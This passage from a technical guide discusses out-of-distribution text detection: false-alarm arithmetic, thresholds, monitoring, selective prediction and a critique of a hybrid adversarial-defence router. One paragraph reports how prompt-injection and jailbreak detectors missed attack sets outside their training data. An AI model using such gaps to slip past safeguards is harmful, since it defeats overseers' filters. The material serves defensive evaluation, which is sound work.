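When OOD text is rare, even a detector with a high AUROC can produce mostly false alarms. If a share π of messages is OOD, and the detector flags a share r of OOD messages and a share f of ID messages, then the share of flags that are correct is

precision = π × r / [π × r + (1 − π) × f]

Suppose 200 of 10,000 messages are OOD, and the threshold catches 95% of those 200. The table uses the false-alarm rates that Zhang and colleagues measured on CLINC150 for the Llama 2 ratio (7 billion parameters) and Podolskiy and colleagues' Mahalanobis method.

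| Detector | AUROC | False-alarm rate | OOD messages caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 ratio | 0.917 | 38.4% | 190 | 3,763 | 4.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.982 | 9.2% | 190 | 902 | 17.4% |

This calculation is valid only if the rates treat OOD text as the positive class. Zhang and colleagues do not specify this, but their results imply it. With medical questions as the ID data, every false-positive rate they report is a multiple of 0.2%, whichever OOD dataset they use, as expected if each rate is a share of the same 500 ID questions.

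Precision looks better on benchmarks because a larger share of their text is OOD. The CLINC150 test set that Podolskiy and colleagues used has about 4,500 ID and 1,000 OOD requests. With that mixture, the same two false-alarm rates would give precisions of 35% and 70%.

A developer can avoid many false alarms by accepting a lower detection rate. Podolskiy and colleagues report error rates with in-distribution text as the positive class and again with out-of-distribution text as the positive class, which gives two possible thresholds for each detector. The next table applies both thresholds to the same 10,000 messages.

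| Detector | Threshold | OOD messages caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio, LSTM | Catch 95% of OOD | 190 | 3,626 |
| Likelihood ratio, LSTM | Flag 5% of ID | 120 | 490 |
| Mahalanobis, RoBERTa | Catch 95% of OOD | 190 | 666 |
| Mahalanobis, RoBERTa | Flag 5% of ID | 185 | 490 |

Catching the last 70 OOD messages with the likelihood ratio causes over 3,000 extra false alarms. This might be acceptable if the system only shows "Did you mean …?" when it flags a message, but probably not if a person has to read every flagged message.

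### A first choice for six situations

The choice of method depends on the data, the expected shift, whether there is an attacker, the length of the texts, access to the model and the budget. The table gives a starting point for six common situations.

| Situation | First choice | When to use something else |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled domain filter | Ratio of pretrained to fine-tuned likelihood, per token | Pretrained vectors if a large model costs too much |
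| Intent classifier with many classes | Mahalanobis distance on the fine-tuned classifier's vectors | Energy score or shrinkage if there are few examples per class |
| Spam or malformed text | Ordinary classifier trained on spam | Perplexity if no spam is available and the text is malformed |
| Moderation under attack | Classifier trained on labelled abuse, plus a separate detector of altered text | Human review for attacks unlike those in training |
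| Short questions to a specialised model | Classifier trained on specialist and general questions | Likelihood ratio of the answer if no general questions are available |
| Model behind an API | Small separate model that scores the input | Comparison of several answers if the main concern is wrong answers |

A domain filter built without labels might have to keep non-legal documents away from a model fine-tuned on legal ones. This is mostly background shift, which likelihood detects well, and the likelihood ratio also corrects for how predictable each text is. When catching 95% of spam in Enron emails, the Llama ratio in Zhang and colleagues had a false-alarm rate of 4.3%, compared with 79.8% for likelihood alone.

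The ratio requires fine-tuning a language model and running every text through it twice. Zhang and colleagues used graphics cards with 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory for their smaller models and 80 gigabytes for those with 13 billion parameters. Uppaal and colleagues also separated whole datasets almost perfectly by using distances between vectors from pretrained RoBERTa, a far smaller model. A developer who already runs a large language model can use its vectors instead. Liu (2024) found in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that a simple detector measuring the angle between such vectors did better than the others compared.

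Mahalanobis distance suits an intent classifier with many classes, because new requests are usually a semantic shift and the class labels contain information that a likelihood ratio ignores. It adds little computation, since the classifier already produces the vectors. Its false-alarm rate depends heavily on which requests are missing from training. On SNIPS, the rate averaged 12.3% across different choices of withheld classes, with a standard deviation of 10.3 percentage points. Podolskiy and colleagues attribute this variation to pairs of similar classes, such as searching for film screenings and searching for creative works. A developer should therefore test the detector on unsupported requests that closely resemble supported ones.

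A method that needs much less compute may also be enough. On CLINC150, MSP from a classifier that used only word counts had an AUROC of 0.915, about the same as the LSTM likelihood ratio's 0.914. This classifier is a useful baseline for checking whether a detector that needs more compute is worth using.

Spam filters usually have examples to learn from, so an ordinary classifier suits them best. On the SMS data, RoBERTa trained on spam caught 95% of it with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. When no spam is available for training, the choice between likelihood and the ratio depends on how the messages are written. The ratio suits fluent spam, as in the Enron emails. Zhang and colleagues found that likelihood had a lower false-alarm rate than the ratio on the misspelled SMS messages (8.8% compared with 48.7%) and on the SpamAssassin emails with their technical headers (9.6% compared with 29.6%).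 The AUROCs on SpamAssassin were almost equal, so a developer who looked only at AUROC would have missed the difference in false-alarm rates.

In moderation, abuse is usually a known class with labelled examples, and much of it is in-distribution for the website. A classifier should therefore identify abuse, while a detector of altered words flags attempts to evade the classifier. A detector for out-of-distribution text would need separate testing, because Chiang and Lee found that out-of-distribution and adversarial text show up in different layers.

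Detectors trained on one type of attack can miss others. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of ProtectAI v1, a classifier trained to recognise prompt injections, which are texts that try to override a system's instructions. It blocked 73.7% of the prompts in DAN, a collection of jailbreaks (prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training), but only 0.6% of those in AdvBench, another collection. NeMoGuard, a jailbreak detector, blocked 96.4% of the DAN prompts, but its training data included DAN. Developers should keep some types of attack out of training and use them only for testing.

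When a specialised model receives short questions, a likelihood score has few tokens to average. The answer-only ratio was the safest of the four that Zhang and colleagues tried, but it is still a poor filter. When set to catch 95% of the general yes/no questions in BoolQ, it also flagged 99.3% of the school mathematics questions and 38.0% of the medical ones. General questions are easy to obtain, so a developer can instead train a classifier to separate them from specialist questions. This should work well because the two kinds of question use very different vocabulary, although Zhang and colleagues did not test it. In a conversation, the detector can also use earlier turns, as Lang and colleagues recommend.

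When an API doesn't return a model's token probabilities, a small language model fine-tuned on past in-distribution messages can still compute the perplexity of each input. This score measures how familiar the input is relative to those messages, so it cannot measure the larger model's knowledge. Tint's *PROOD* instead evaluates each prompt together with the model's response, because the response can reveal a problem that isn't apparent from the prompt. It also works without training examples for the task.

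### Setting a threshold without OOD data

A developer without OOD examples can still control the false-alarm rate by setting the threshold on held-out ID text, as in the earlier example of 1,000 film reviews. More texts make this control more precise. With a target of 5%, a threshold set on 1,000 texts will usually give a true rate between about 3.7% and 6.4%, while one set on 100 texts could give a rate anywhere from about 2% to 10%.

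Thresholds rarely carry over from one source to another. Abouzaid and colleagues used entropy to reject suspicious inputs and chose a separate threshold for each dataset, ranging from 0.67 to 4.60. A developer should set a new threshold after retraining the classifier, changing the language model or adding a class.

Once the system is running, regular checks can show whether the threshold still works:

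1. Record the share of messages that the detector flags each day. At a rate of 5%, 1,000 messages should produce about 50 flags, with a standard deviation of 7. A day with 80 flags is therefore unlikely to be chance.
2. Read a random sample of the flagged messages to find out whether the increase comes from OOD text or from a change in ordinary messages. This sample also gives an estimate of precision.
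3. Read some accepted messages with scores close to the threshold, where missed OOD text is most likely to be.
4. Compute the threshold again on recent messages that people have confirmed as ID.

The third step is necessary because a random sample of accepted messages contains few misses. In the Llama example above, the detector accepts 6,047 messages, of which 10 are OOD. A random sample of 200 would contain a missed message only about a third of the time. Checking messages near the threshold finds more misses, but it will not find OOD texts that the detector scores as completely ordinary. To find those, a developer can ask people to write unsupported requests, as Gangal and colleagues did for ROSTD, and use the requests only for testing.

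The confirmation in the fourth step prevents two errors. If 2% of the recent messages are OOD and all have extreme scores, a threshold that flags 5% of the whole sample flags only about 3% of ID messages, so it catches less OOD text than the developer intended. If the developer instead sets the threshold using only messages the detector accepted, it becomes stricter with each update because the most unusual ID messages are missing. After three such updates, a detector that started at a 5% false-alarm rate would flag 18.5% of ID messages.

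### When to predict errors instead

Selective prediction, unlike OOD detection, aims to answer when the answer is likely to be right and abstain otherwise, wherever the text comes from. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) treats both as separate tests of an uncertainty score, alongside a third test with altered inputs.

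The accuracies that Arora and colleagues measured show how much the goals of detecting OOD text and avoiding errors can differ. A system that receives 900 SST-2 film reviews and 100 Yelp reviews would mislabel 6.1% of them. If a perfect OOD detector rejected all the Yelp reviews, the error rate on the rest would be 6.2%. With 900 SNLI examples and 100 RTE examples, rejecting the RTE examples would lower the error rate from 12.2% to 9.9%. In both cases, the remaining errors are on ID texts, which a perfect OOD detector never flags.

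Selective prediction is the better goal when the existing labels still apply to new text and wrong answers are the main concern. OOD detection is more useful when new text may fit none of the labels, because any label the system gives such a text is wrong. Lang and colleagues also suggest showing some of the detected texts to annotators so that the system can learn new tasks from them.

To set up selective prediction, a developer needs labelled examples of the text that the system will receive. Suppose the developer sorts 1,000 such examples by the classifier's confidence, and the top 800 contain 8 errors. If the system answers only when confidence is at least as high as it was for the 800th example, it will answer 80% of texts with an error rate of 1%. A second model can also supply the score. According to Podolskiy and colleagues, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained one to predict which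 inputs the first model would get wrong.

The error rate holds only for text similar to the sample. If book reviews become much more common than they were in the sample, the developer has to measure the error rate again. An OOD detector can warn of such a change even if the system does not reject the flagged texts.

Deciding whether an answer is correct is harder when a language model writes free text. Researchers often compare the words in the answer with a reference answer, or ask another language model to judge it. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the results from these methods differ enough to change which uncertainty score looks best. Perplexity was among the top three scores in 12.5% of their tests when they judged correctness by the average of several judge models, and in 44.4% when they chose the measure of correctness most favourable to perplexity each time.

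Even random errors in the correctness labels distort the results. If a share p of the labels is wrong at random, the measured AUROC becomes

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

If 10% of labels are wrong, a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear as 0.74. Random errors reduce every score in the same way and preserve the ranking on average, but systematic errors can favour one score over another. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend using tasks whose answers can be checked exactly, such as mathematics or code, or averaging over several judges. Using four judges roughly halved the variation in their estimates.

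### Combining detectors

Combining two detectors can catch text that one alone would miss, but it can also raise more false alarms. If a developer flags a message when either its perplexity or its likelihood ratio is too high, and each score flags 5% of ID text, the combined false-alarm rate can be as high as 10%. Setting each threshold to flag 2.5% of ID text keeps the total at 5% or less. The combination could then catch both misspelled and fluent spam, but with a lower detection rate for each.

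Flagging text only when both detectors flag it reduces false alarms but misses more OOD text. If each detector catches 80% of OOD text and flags 5% of ID text, and their errors are independent, together they catch 64% of OOD text and flag 0.25% of ID text. Errors are rarely independent when detectors use the same hidden vectors, so a developer should measure the combined false-alarm rate on held-out text.

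A system can also choose between methods for each input. Abouzaid and colleagues built such a system around Llama 3, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and three methods:

- The entropy method refuses an input when the model's prediction of the first output token is too spread out.
- The uncertainty method fine-tunes the model to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to its answers, depending on whether the original model answered the training question correctly.
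- The geometric method removes the strongest direction of variation from the token vectors, and it never refuses.

A small network, the router, chooses which of the three methods handles each input, using 31 features of the input and of the methods' results. For comparison, Abouzaid and colleagues tested FreeLB, a form of adversarial training that alters word embeddings. They attacked the models by changing letters and words.

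The table shows accuracy on two of the four ID datasets, FEVER (fact-checking) and CSQA (common-sense questions), and on two OOD datasets. Accuracy counts only the questions that a model answered. The last column gives the share of questions that the router refused.

| Data | Undefended | FreeLB | Uncertainty | Geometric | Router | Router refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, clean | 51.8% | 76.3% | 64.5% | 81.7% | 95.1% | 14.1% |
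| FEVER, attacked | 24.5% | 67.3% | 63.5% | 76.3% | 89.4% | 81.1% |
| CSQA, clean | 68.1% | 74.1% | 75.1% | 78.6% | 89.4% | 0.1% |
| CSQA, attacked | 48.0% | 22.1% | 68.6% | 70.5% | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| Aerospace (OOD), clean | 49.0% | 62.5% | – | – | 92.5% | Not reported |
| Aerospace (OOD), attacked | 45.0% | 45.5% | – | – | 85.0% | 62.0% |
| Climate (OOD), clean | 45.0% | 48.0% | – | – | 91.4% | Not reported |
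| Climate (OOD), attacked | 27.0% | 34.2% | – | – | 84.1% | 79.1% |

FreeLB made the model more accurate on clean text but did not protect it consistently against attacks. On attacked CSQA questions, the model trained with FreeLB did much worse than the undefended model. Abouzaid and colleagues attribute this to FreeLB making small changes to embeddings in training, whereas the attacks change whole words. The uncertainty method was more consistent under attack, but it refused 22% to 63% of attacked questions, depending on the dataset.

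The router had the highest accuracy in every row, largely because it refused so many attacked questions. It answered only 18.9% of attacked FEVER questions, so it got 17% of all attacked FEVER questions right and 2% wrong. The geometric method answered all of them and got 76% right and 24% wrong. On attacked climate questions, the router gave fewer correct answers than the undefended model (18% compared with 27%) but also far fewer wrong ones (3% compared with 73%).

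On clean ID text, the router's advantage depends on the dataset. With refused questions included in the total, it answered 89% of CSQA questions correctly, compared with 79% for the geometric method. On FEVER, both answered 82% correctly. On clean OOD text, the two methods can't be compared without their refusal rates, because a model can reach 92.5% accuracy by answering only the easiest questions.

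Abouzaid and colleagues count refusing an attacked question as a success. This makes sense for a malicious prompt, but their attacks include misspellings such as "plaaying" for "playing", which honest users could easily type. A system that refused most questions with such errors would frustrate them.

The exact figures may also be unreliable. The router reportedly answered 13.5% of attacked CSQA questions, but 14.5% reportedly led to wrong answers, which is impossible if both percentages refer to the same questions. In addition, one of the router's features measures the change in meaning between the original and the altered text. A deployed system receives only the altered text, so if the tests used this feature, the router may recognise attacks less well in practice.
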